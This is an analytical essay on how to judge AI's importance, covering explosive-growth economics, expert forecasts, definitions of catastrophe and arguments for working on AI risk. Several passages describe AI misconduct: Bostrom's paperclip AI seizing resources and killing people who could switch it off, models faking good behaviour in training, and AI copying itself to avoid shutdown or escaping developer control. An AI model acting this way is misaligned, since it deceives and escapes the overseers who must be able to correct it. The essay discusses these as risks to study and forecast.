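The argument for explosive growth is that AI could remove a current limit on growth, the supply of workers. A factory owner who buys more machines soon runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If AI and robots could do the operators' work, the owner could use the profits to buy more machines *and* more operators, then spend the resulting profits on more of both. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, describes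 this as capital that would "self-replicate". If AI also did research, capital would "self-improve", and growth would speed up further. The review concludes that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about half, if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, agree that automation makes growth accelerate but find the acceleration "remarkably slow". They attribute this to "weak links", tasks that hold up everything else and that other tasks can't easily replace. They put the bottleneck argument that Ramani and Wang illustrated with essays and buildings into a model fitted to the history of automation.

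Weak links limit the total gain in output, but the economy can still grow explosively for a short time if machines take over the other tasks quickly enough. Suppose that everything people buy takes ten hours of human work, and that machines take over nine of them. The same workforce can then make ten times as much, and better machines can't raise output further until they take over the tenth hour. If this happens over thirty years, the economy grows by about 8% a year. If it happens over nine years, the economy grows by close to 30% a year and then stops growing. Anyone who expects such a burst has to explain why firms, regulators and customers would let machines take over nine-tenths of the work within a decade.

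### Forecasts and figures in 2026

Most economists don't expect that to happen. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

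They then asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double output in twenty years. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. AI would account for about half of the fall, or around ten million lost jobs. Measuring only growth would miss much of this change.

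A growth rate of 3.5% seems low for a world in which machines outperform people at most things. Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, where AI does less than that. But Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenario described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could all delay its use. To explain their main forecasts, the economists cited delays in adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. They may be right, or they may find it hard to imagine an economy unlike any in their data. We can't tell which from the survey.

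Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Demonstrating a more capable model would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

Actual figures are still hard to interpret. The rise of 0.7 percentage points in American productivity growth that Syverson discusses is ten times as large as the gain Acemoglu expected from AI, though the two use somewhat different measures of productivity. If AI caused more than about a tenth of the rise, Acemoglu's estimate was too low, but Syverson is unsure how much AI contributed.

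Spending on AI further complicates the measurement, because GDP includes the cost of a data centre in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever does anything useful with the computers inside. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom was responsible for roughly half of American growth in early 2025. Most of that contribution was investment, which shows that companies expected AI to matter. The same spending would have raised GDP even if they were wrong.

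### Is growth the right thing to measure?

Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argues that people who worry about AI should care about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and should not define AI's importance by growth. Both would result from more capable AI, but they depend on different capabilities and would follow after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them to arrive together. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

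He offers several ways that could happen. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than millions of workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might be clever enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. A government might keep its best systems secret, so that no business could use them. Regulation could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the rules. In some of these cases, annual economic growth might jump from 3% to 300% without pausing at 30%, so a person waiting for 30% would get no warning.

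By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. But world economic growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. Anyone in Mexico or Java who relied on economic growth to tell whether something important was happening would have noticed more than a century too late.

A critic commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay disputed this reading of the figures. Britain's population was already growing by 0.14% a year before 1700, which was very fast for the time. Had the world's population grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have multiplied about four thousand times, rather than perhaps fifty. The critic therefore argued that growth had already accelerated by the time Europeans took control of the oceans, and that this was visible in the right countries. Kokotajlo agreed that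 the leading countries are a better guide than the world as a whole, and conceded that the industrial revolution supports his case less than he had thought. He maintained his main point that extraordinary things can happen early in an acceleration.

The researcher Paul Christiano remains unconvinced for another reason, according to Kokotajlo. Christiano expects companies to turn new AI into products much faster than they did with earlier inventions, within the months or years before a much better version appears. Each generation of AI would then affect growth before the next one arrived. People can check this claim about diffusion by measuring how long firms take to put each new model to serious use. If the delay stays at several years while the models keep improving, Kokotajlo's position becomes stronger.

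A commenter, Matthew Barnett, adds that growth may fall at first. He quotes a textbook in which the economists Aghion and Howitt write that the steam engine, the dynamo and the computer all required costly reorganization before they brought economic benefits. For example, a factory that closes for three months to convert its machines to electricity produces less that year. Weak growth in the early years of AI would therefore be poor evidence that AI doesn't matter.

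GDP might also fail to reflect a huge change even after it has happened. It counts each product roughly in proportion to what people spend on it. If people spend 1% of their income on a product and its output doubles in a year, growth rises by about one percentage point. If the product then becomes so cheap that people spend only 0.01% of their income on it, another doubling adds a hundredth of a point, however much they enjoy having more of it. Trammell (2026) discusses this kind of problem in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. In his colleague Anson Ho's summary, technological progress could, in principle, become many orders of magnitude faster with hardly any change in GDP growth. Trammell still thinks the world is probably on the verge of its largest technological and economic transition.

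Growth figures are therefore much better evidence for a large change than against one. If the world economy grew by 30% a year for several years, few people could deny that AI was a big deal, unless the growth was a recovery from a disaster. If growth stays at 3%, Davidson's threshold has not been met and forecasts of explosive growth by that date are wrong, but AI could still have changed who holds power, how many people work or what they do with their time.

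### The claims on both yardsticks

The table places the main claims on both measures. The figures for the internet and electricity are rough because economists can't cleanly separate one technology's contribution from everything else happening at the time. The rows describe only typical cases. An AI that took control of governments before companies started using it, for instance, would belong at level 10 with no extra growth.

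| Claim about AI | Technological Richter Scale | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| It is disruptive | 6 or above, depending on how much of society the disruption reaches | No change needed, since one product can replace another without raising total output |
| It is as big as the internet | A low 8 | Up to about one extra percentage point a year, for perhaps a decade |
| It is transformative, as electricity was | A high 8 | Up to about one extra percentage point a year, for several decades |
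| It is transformative, as the industrial revolution was | 9 | A lasting change in the growth rate: to about 5% a year if the change adds two points, or about 30% if it multiplies growth by ten |
| It causes explosive growth | No fixed level, but probably 9 or 10 if the growth lasts | 30% a year or more, so that output doubles at least every 2.6 years |

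## Catastrophe: how bad rather than how big

An economy could grow by 30% a year while nearly everyone became richer, or while the few people who owned the machines kept everyone else poor. Silver's levels don't separate good changes from bad ones either, since level 9 contains both the printing press and nuclear weapons. Someone who calls AI a big deal because it might cause a disaster is making a claim about harm, which needs a separate scale.

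### Fifty deaths, ten million deaths, no future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002 with *Existential Risks*, which used it for threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. His later definition, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, covers only *premature* extinction and the loss of *desirable* development. The qualifiers matter because humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, and a future full of clever machines isn't worth much if nobody in it lives well.

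The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could take the form of extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, or a permanent dystopia. The number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether an event qualifies. A plague that killed seven of the world's eight billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt civilization. A world dictatorship that could never fall might be one even if it killed nobody.

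Other definitions of catastrophe set a much lower threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes wars and plagues like those of the past. Its threshold is roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009).

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that the state enacted in September 2025, has a far lower threshold. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

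- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's threshold, and the death of all eight billion people would be 160 million times the threshold. A company and a philosopher could both warn of "catastrophe from AI" when one means an event as deadly as a serious train crash and the other means the end of humanity.

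The low number makes sense in a law whose purpose is disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A threshold of ten million deaths would be too high for that purpose. The exact figure is still a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

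The law also leaves out some harms far larger than its threshold. If a medical chatbot made a thousand separate fatal mistakes, no single incident would reach 50 deaths. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, no matter how many people it might kill.

At the other end of the scale, the philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks the term "existential catastrophe" still needs work. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

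E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The choice of α can determine whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, which extinction would reduce to 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. It has a 30% chance of falling and leaving the future as good as before, but if it lasts, the future is worth nothing. The takeover reduces the expected value to 30, a loss of 70%, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

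Greaves also considers what happens if the dictatorship is secretly permanent and people find out years later. The discovery sharply lowers everyone's expectations for the future, but it would be odd to call the news itself a catastrophe. She therefore prefers to count only what an event would cause, not what it reveals. Her definition also assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which some philosophers deny, for instance because of the harm humans do to other animals.

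### Four combinations

To compare size with harm, we need a threshold for each. In the table below, a large change is at least as big as the one electricity brought, and a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller change** | AI drafts letters and writes code, and growth rises by half a percentage point | A few people use AI to help make a pathogen that kills ten million, in a world otherwise like today's |
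| **Large change** | AI does most research and office work, and people share the proceeds | AI does most research and office work, and then people lose control of it and millions die |

The pathogen case requires the least from AI. A model only has to help a would-be attacker with the steps they can't manage alone, and it could do that even if most offices and factories hardly used it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a 2022 study by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which investigated whether machine learning could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. She concludes that such tools, combined with expert knowledge, can make chemical weapons substantially easier to develop. Designing a molecule is still far from making and spreading it, but the example shows that an AI system can be dangerous without transforming the economy.

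A catastrophe can also leave the world's long-run course mostly unchanged. The Black Death, for example, barely changed the long-run trends on Muehlhauser's chart. An economist could therefore show that AI will add little to growth while showing almost nothing about whether it will help someone start a plague.

Whether a technology can bring large change without catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. Railways changed the nineteenth century enormously without causing a global catastrophe, but single train crashes have killed more than 50 people. If 50 deaths counted as a catastrophe, hardly any important technology would be free of one.

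A forecaster can assign probability to more than one of the four boxes. When Mira and Paul made identical forecasts, they expected a smaller change but put a 1% chance on a deadly AI disaster. Each could reasonably spend money on preventing it while planning for a fairly ordinary economy.

If "catastrophe" means an existential one, however, the top-right box is empty. Size and harm are not independent at that extreme, because the permanent loss of humanity's potential would be a larger change than electricity brought, even if a modest AI system caused it.

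### Very good or very bad

Silver and Mowshowitz both think that the result of AI reaching level 10, the top of Silver's scale, would be either very good or very bad. Silver puts the odds of a very good one at about even, and Mowshowitz thinks they are worse. Mowshowitz is much more optimistic about lower levels. If AI stopped at level 8, he would give an extraordinarily good outcome at least a 70% chance.

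He is pessimistic about level 10 because he expects competition to be enough to cause a bad outcome, even without an AI that hates people or a single dramatic failure. A company that lets its AI make decisions without waiting for a manager will outperform one that waits, and the same goes for countries. People hand over more and more control to avoid losing, until the AIs control the future. He thinks this could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because the owners would still be competing with one another.

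This is a good reason to expect the stakes to rise with AI's power, but a middling result is still possible. People might keep a modest share of the world's resources because the AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving it to them, a possibility Mowshowitz includes in his own list of arguments for optimism. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much better the future could have been, which is again Greaves's question about α.

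This is why Mowshowitz wants people who promise a good outcome to say so if they are really predicting that AI will stay small. He thinks most of these people are predicting that, leaving aside arguments he considers nonsense. He lists more than thirty arguments that AI won't reach level 10, including that progress is about to level off, that AI will always be too unreliable for important work, and that it can never invent anything new. His list of reasons why level 10 might go well has thirteen entries.

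He is probably right that many people give this kind of reassurance, though he is relying on his impression. He is certainly right that the reassurance is fragile. Anyone who felt safe because they thought AI could never produce new ideas needs another reason now that it solves research-level math problems.

A sceptic can reply that expecting AI to stay small is a good reason to expect no disaster from level 10. The chance of that disaster is the chance that AI reaches level 10 multiplied by the chance that things then go badly. Suppose Paul gives a 10% chance to level 10 and a 50% chance to disaster if AI gets there, while Mira gives 50% to level 10 and 10% to disaster. Both get 5%. Paul should worry more if AI becomes more powerful than he expected, and Mira should worry more if companies find it harder to control than she expected. Mowshowitz's request for clarity is useful because the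 5% alone doesn't show which evidence would change either person's mind.

The sceptic can also object to the definition of level 10. A person could expect AI to multiply economic growth by ten and still expect governments to control it, just as they control armies that could overthrow them. Because Silver's main example of level 10 is AI taking control from humans, this argument about who holds power in a hugely changed world can seem like an argument that AI will stay small. Calling it a prediction of level 8 would hide the part that Mowshowitz most wants to discuss.

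Someone could also agree with Mowshowitz about how powerful AI will become but, as a reader commenting on his post pointed out, not expect it to happen in this century. Such a person would see little danger to anyone now alive.

### A catastrophe without a decisive moment

The argument so far assumes that an existential catastrophe happens at a particular time. Ord explicitly calls it "the decisive moment of human history". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks this is only one way AI could destroy humanity's future.

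She calls the usual picture the *decisive* hypothesis. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips. The disaster has a single source, the AI, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire more. It gets more computers because they help it make more paperclips, and the computers make it better at acquiring factories and power stations. It may kill people because they could switch it off.

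Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage. The damage weakens the institutions that would normally repair it, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos are so common that people no longer agree on basic facts, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots spread, and people don't believe official announcements because they no longer trust any source. Governments busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilization may never recover.

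No system in the story is superintelligent, which weakens the link between size and harm that Mowshowitz relies on. AI whose capabilities suggest level 8 could still produce a level 10 outcome. Anyone who feels safe because AI will only ever be a tool would have to explain why millions of badly used tools couldn't do the same damage.

The hardest step to justify is the one from collapse to *permanent* collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have fallen before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is Covid, a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it isn't evidence that recovery from a worse shock would be impossible. Her story would need a further reason why the survivors could not rebuild over the following thousand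 years.

She also answers the complaint that the accumulative hypothesis is too complicated to be useful. She thinks the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor how harms combine and should simulate when a society might reach a tipping point. Until they can say where such a point lies, almost any harm from AI could be described as a step towards the end of civilization, and the hypothesis will be difficult to test.

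Even so, the distinction matters for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, similar to international controls on nuclear weapons. For an accumulative catastrophe, she wants many specialized bodies to share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system. Because SB 53 requires a single incident, it might cover the attack on the power grids in her story but not the years of damage that made the attack so destructive.

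Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also connects people who worry about human survival with people who work on AI ethics, two groups who often see each other as a distraction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his own fears were different from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher, and that he did not consider her concerns "existentially serious". If harms can accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, surveillance and disinformation could matter to both groups.

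### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about existential catastrophe from AI and asked them to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants.

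Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median probability of AI causing this by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

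The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. But their answers changed a lot when the researchers asked about a wider set of harms, which included extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI reducing average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
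| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Their probability of the wider harms was less than five times as high by the same date, and only a third higher over a thousand years. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.) Widening the definition of harm narrowed the gap more than extending the deadline by nine centuries did. The sceptics gave a 4% probability that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse by 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2%.

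80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. This is accurate, but "catastrophe" covers much more there than in the question about 2100. The two groups' totals are similar, but one group mostly fears extinction within a lifetime and the other sees most of the danger centuries away. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023, and many participants said they weren't confident about such distant events. The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how divided experts are in general.

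The study does provide a small test of Mowshowitz's claim that optimists expect AI to stay small. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics gave only a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2071, compared with 43% in the concerned group. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected AI to become very capable but doubted the speed and size of its effects, partly because robots lag behind software and partly because people might decide not to deploy such AI widely. Much of this fits Mowshowitz's description. But some sceptics made an argument about harm instead, expecting powerful AI to act on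 its own and turn out well because people or other AIs would keep it under control.

The participants also disagreed about how growth and danger are connected. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI. Others saw such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both inferences are reasonable, so a forecast of explosive growth is not a substitute for a forecast of catastrophe.

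A version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The institute's larger 2022 tournament had found a similar split between experts and superforecasters. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that did occur.

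Sceptics who turn out to be wrong about AI's progress should be less sure of their timelines, but by their own account they need not change their view of the danger very much. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would conclude if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, and calculated that learning whether it had would make a typical pair from opposite groups disagree slightly more. The question most likely to reduce their disagreement was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave that a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and would raise their probability of existential catastrophe about tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. If it didn't, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23%.

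## From an important technology to a reason to work on it

Anyone who agrees with the most worried experts in the 2023 debate has good reason to want somebody to prevent a catastrophe. But whether a particular person should work on AI also depends on whether the work could change anything. Garfinkel examined that question in his 2018 talk to effective altruists, who try to find out where their money and careers would do the most good.

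### The argument and its missing step

He named it the "AI is a big deal" argument, and it goes like this:

1. The effects that matter most are those that reach future generations.
2. Technology will make the distant future very different from today.
3. AI stands out among technologies as likely to cause especially large changes.
4. So working on AI is a good way to shape the future.

He accepts most of the first three claims. The world is very different from what it was a thousand years ago, mainly because of technology. If machines can eventually do everything people can do, the world will change greatly again, whatever else happens.

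The first claim is the most controversial, since many people care more about those alive now, but they may not need it to justify working on AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, suggests that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest risks from AI. For example, Mira and Paul's 1% chance of a disaster that kills more than a million people amounts to more than 10,000 expected deaths, mostly of people who are already alive. A programme that cut the chance to 0.9% would save over 1,000 lives on average. Even without the first claim, the argument would still need evidence that the programme could do this.

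Garfinkel rejects the inference to the fourth claim. Electricity, steel and the wheel changed the world enormously, but it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early on that would have had a lasting, foreseeably good effect. He imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialization to go well for people living today. The man has correctly identified the most important development of his time, but he still has no obvious way to improve it. He lacks leverage, which is the extent to which acting now can lastingly change the outcome in a foreseeable direction.

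Two years later Garfinkel tried to think of what such a person could have done, in an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. An altruist in 1750 might have helped inventions spread abroad faster, so that a different country led the world, or tried to speed up growth in general. But England's dominance faded within about two centuries anyway, and its institutions may have been too hard for any one person to change. Some people of that time did have a lasting influence by means other than steering the steam engine, such as the campaigners against the slave trade who organized in London in 1787.

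A person can also act too early. An ancient Greek who noticed that some eels give electric shocks could have done nothing about twentieth-century power grids. But few people think about a technology that is still far off, so a small group may be able to set the terms of the debate. In the 1970s, scientists met to discuss the ethics of genetic engineering long before it had large effects, and wrote early codes of conduct. Lempel and colleagues report that some of these norms have survived, though they are partly out of date and don't cover some experiments that many people consider dangerous.

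A questioner at the 2018 talk objected that AI is different from the steam engine because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel partly agreed, saying that people may hand more and more responsibility to machines until they can't take it back, and that anyone who could shape that handover would have a great deal of leverage. But he doubted that work done today would affect the handover much if it takes a thousand years. Someone who expects strong AGI within a decade has less reason to share that doubt.

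### War, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then tested three more specific reasons to work on AI, and found a gap in each.

One risk is that AI could make the world less stable. Countries competing for its benefits might fight a war that does permanent damage. The later interview gives the example of two nuclear powers, which are unlikely to attack each other while each can strike back. If AI helped one of them locate the other's missiles, or follow its submarines with underwater drones, the other could no longer rely on being able to strike back and might be tempted to attack first in a crisis.

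He considered such dangers plausible but so under-studied that nobody knew how worried to be. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, a war would also have to be large enough to affect it. He said a mid-sized war might not be, and admitted that this was somewhat callous. Readers who reject the first claim can ignore whether a war would affect the distant future, since the deaths would be reason enough to prevent it. But he told Lempel and colleagues that AI may be the wrong place to start even if the aim is to prevent war, which is a problem for both kinds of reader. Hypersonic missiles could be just as destabilizing, and relations between the United States and China, or the choice of a president, might matter more than either technology.

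Another reason is lock-in. Decisions about AI might stick, as the QWERTY keyboard did, and later generations would have to live with them. He thinks the framers of the US constitution would probably be horrified by how powerful presidents have become, but glad that the separation of powers survives. Rules about who controls AI, or values that people build into it, might last even longer.

History has few examples on the scale this argument needs. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but ancient Egypt was a great power for about as long and has little influence today. It is even harder to find cases in which people could have predicted which choice would turn out well. In 2018 Garfinkel thought that irreversible decisions about AI were probably not coming soon, even if progress was rapid.

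The last reason is accidents, in which AI does something its makers didn't intend and civilization never recovers. Bostrom's story of the paperclip maker is the standard illustration, but Garfinkel found it hard to match to real AI. The story assumes that one system suddenly becomes far more capable than all others. Its owner also gives it a goal after it has become capable, whereas developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is learning. Finally, the story treats human wishes as too subtle for a machine to learn, although machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can write down exact rules for either.

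Modern chatbots are evidence for his last point, since they often work out what people want from a vague request. But a system can represent what people want accurately and still act against it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a system might behave well during training and pursue other aims once it had more power. It cites early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour. This version of the argument is better than the paperclip story because it needs neither a misunderstood instruction nor a single system that leaps ahead of the rest, but it is also a new reason for a conclusion people had already reached.

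### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

Garfinkel had warned about this pattern, which he called justification drift. A community stays as interested in AI as before, but its reasons change. He compared it to a car's "check engine" light, which comes on when the engine may be fine but the driver should have a look. He admitted that his own reasons had drifted. Accidents first drew him to the subject, and he later put more weight on instability. He also knew researchers who had once feared a single sudden jump in capability and now feared accidents for reasons that didn't require one.

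People can have good reasons to change their arguments. Looking at how their confidence changes helps show whether they do. Suppose Mira gives AI a 10% chance of causing a disaster, mostly because she thinks there could be a sudden jump. If she stops believing in the jump, her estimate should fall. It should rise again only if she finds a danger she hadn't already counted. If it stays at 10% throughout, her arguments probably never had much influence on it.

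Sceptics can shift their reasons too. Someone might have dismissed AI in 2019 because it could barely write a coherent page, in 2023 because it failed hard science questions, and in 2026 because robots are clumsy. Each reason may have been accurate at the time, but after the first two stopped being true, that person should have become less sure that AI could be dismissed.

Garfinkel thought his audience was especially prone to drift. They found AI fun to talk about, it had become part of their culture, and nobody would know for a long time whether their work had helped. They also got little correction from outside. Many AI researchers dismissed the fears, but hardly any had explained point by point where the published arguments failed.

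That was still largely true two years later, when MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, described deep criticism from outsiders as limited so far. It is no longer true, because critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out their disagreements in detail, and the sceptics in the 2023 debate spent weeks arguing about theirs. Anyone who still holds the old conclusion can't justify leaving such critics unanswered by saying that none exist.

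### Could AI make a decision last?

Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in rest on a historical record in which every institution depended on people, who die, change their minds and lose wars. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would remove this weakness. Priests and judges reinterpret a text over the centuries, until the people who wrote it might not recognize the result. An AI that held a regime's values would be a program, so the regime could store exact copies in many places and check later versions against them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought such a regime could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if AI also ran the police and the army and no rival was strong enough to interfere.

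If they are right, the short duration of past empires is weak evidence about how long future ones would last. But they argue only that lock-in would be feasible. An altruist today also needs to know which decisions will matter and what can be done about them now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to supply that part. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that, if current trends continue, the total research effort of AI systems will be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matches human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. Human institutions wouldn't speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's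 ultimatum.

It may seem sensible to leave most of the resulting problems to superintelligent AI, provided that people can control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, for instance, searching harder by hand gains only a few years. But they argue that some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence arrives:

- Before anyone knows who will build it first, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Both could therefore agree to share. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign.
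- A small group might use weaker AI to seize a government. It would then also control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would restore the balance of power.
- AI researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their jobs.
- Governments may make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted for nearly 60 years.

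The agreement to share power is the kind of opportunity the Englishman of 1780 couldn't find. It might or might not be reached, its effects might last, and most people can see which result would be better. It would be difficult to enforce, because the winner would have a strong incentive to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard.

It is hard to tell whether some of their other ideas would help or harm. One way they suggest to slow the explosion in AI's abilities is to start it *sooner*, so that the changes spread over more years. That might give people more time to react at the critical stage, or it might just bring the danger closer. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to seize power but also more power to begin with. Better surveillance could stop a terrorist, but it could also keep a dictator in office. Someone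 could devote a career to any of these ideas and make things worse, which is why Garfinkel's idea of leverage requires the effect to be foreseeable.

The whole case also depends on speed. If progress in AI slowed and the century of change took a full century, institutions would have time to learn by trial and error, and most of these deadlines would come later.

### Is this an unusually good time to act?

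MacAskill used to doubt that people alive today have exceptional leverage. In the blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), he separated two beliefs that he often found in the same people. The first is that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects in the very distant future. The second is that we live at the most influential time ever, sometimes called the hinge of history. Someone who accepts the first but rejects the second might do best to save money for others to spend later.

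In the 2020 paper, MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them. If a prehistoric hunter's choice settled the entire human future but the hunter had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. The Englishman of 1780 was in much the same position.

MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim that we live at the hinge of history. The first starts from how many people may ever live. If the total is a hundred trillion, a randomly chosen person has a one in a hundred million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. By comparison, a typical medical trial with a barely significant result favours its hypothesis by a factor of about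 three. MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they live at the most important moment in history are more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning. He compares this to a pack of cards dealt in perfect order, which should make everyone suspect that nobody shuffled it.

The other argument for saving money to spend later is that future people may know better how to use it. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. We would rather that person had left us their money than spent it on good works. People in 2200 may well feel the same about us, and money invested at 5% a year until then would grow several thousandfold.

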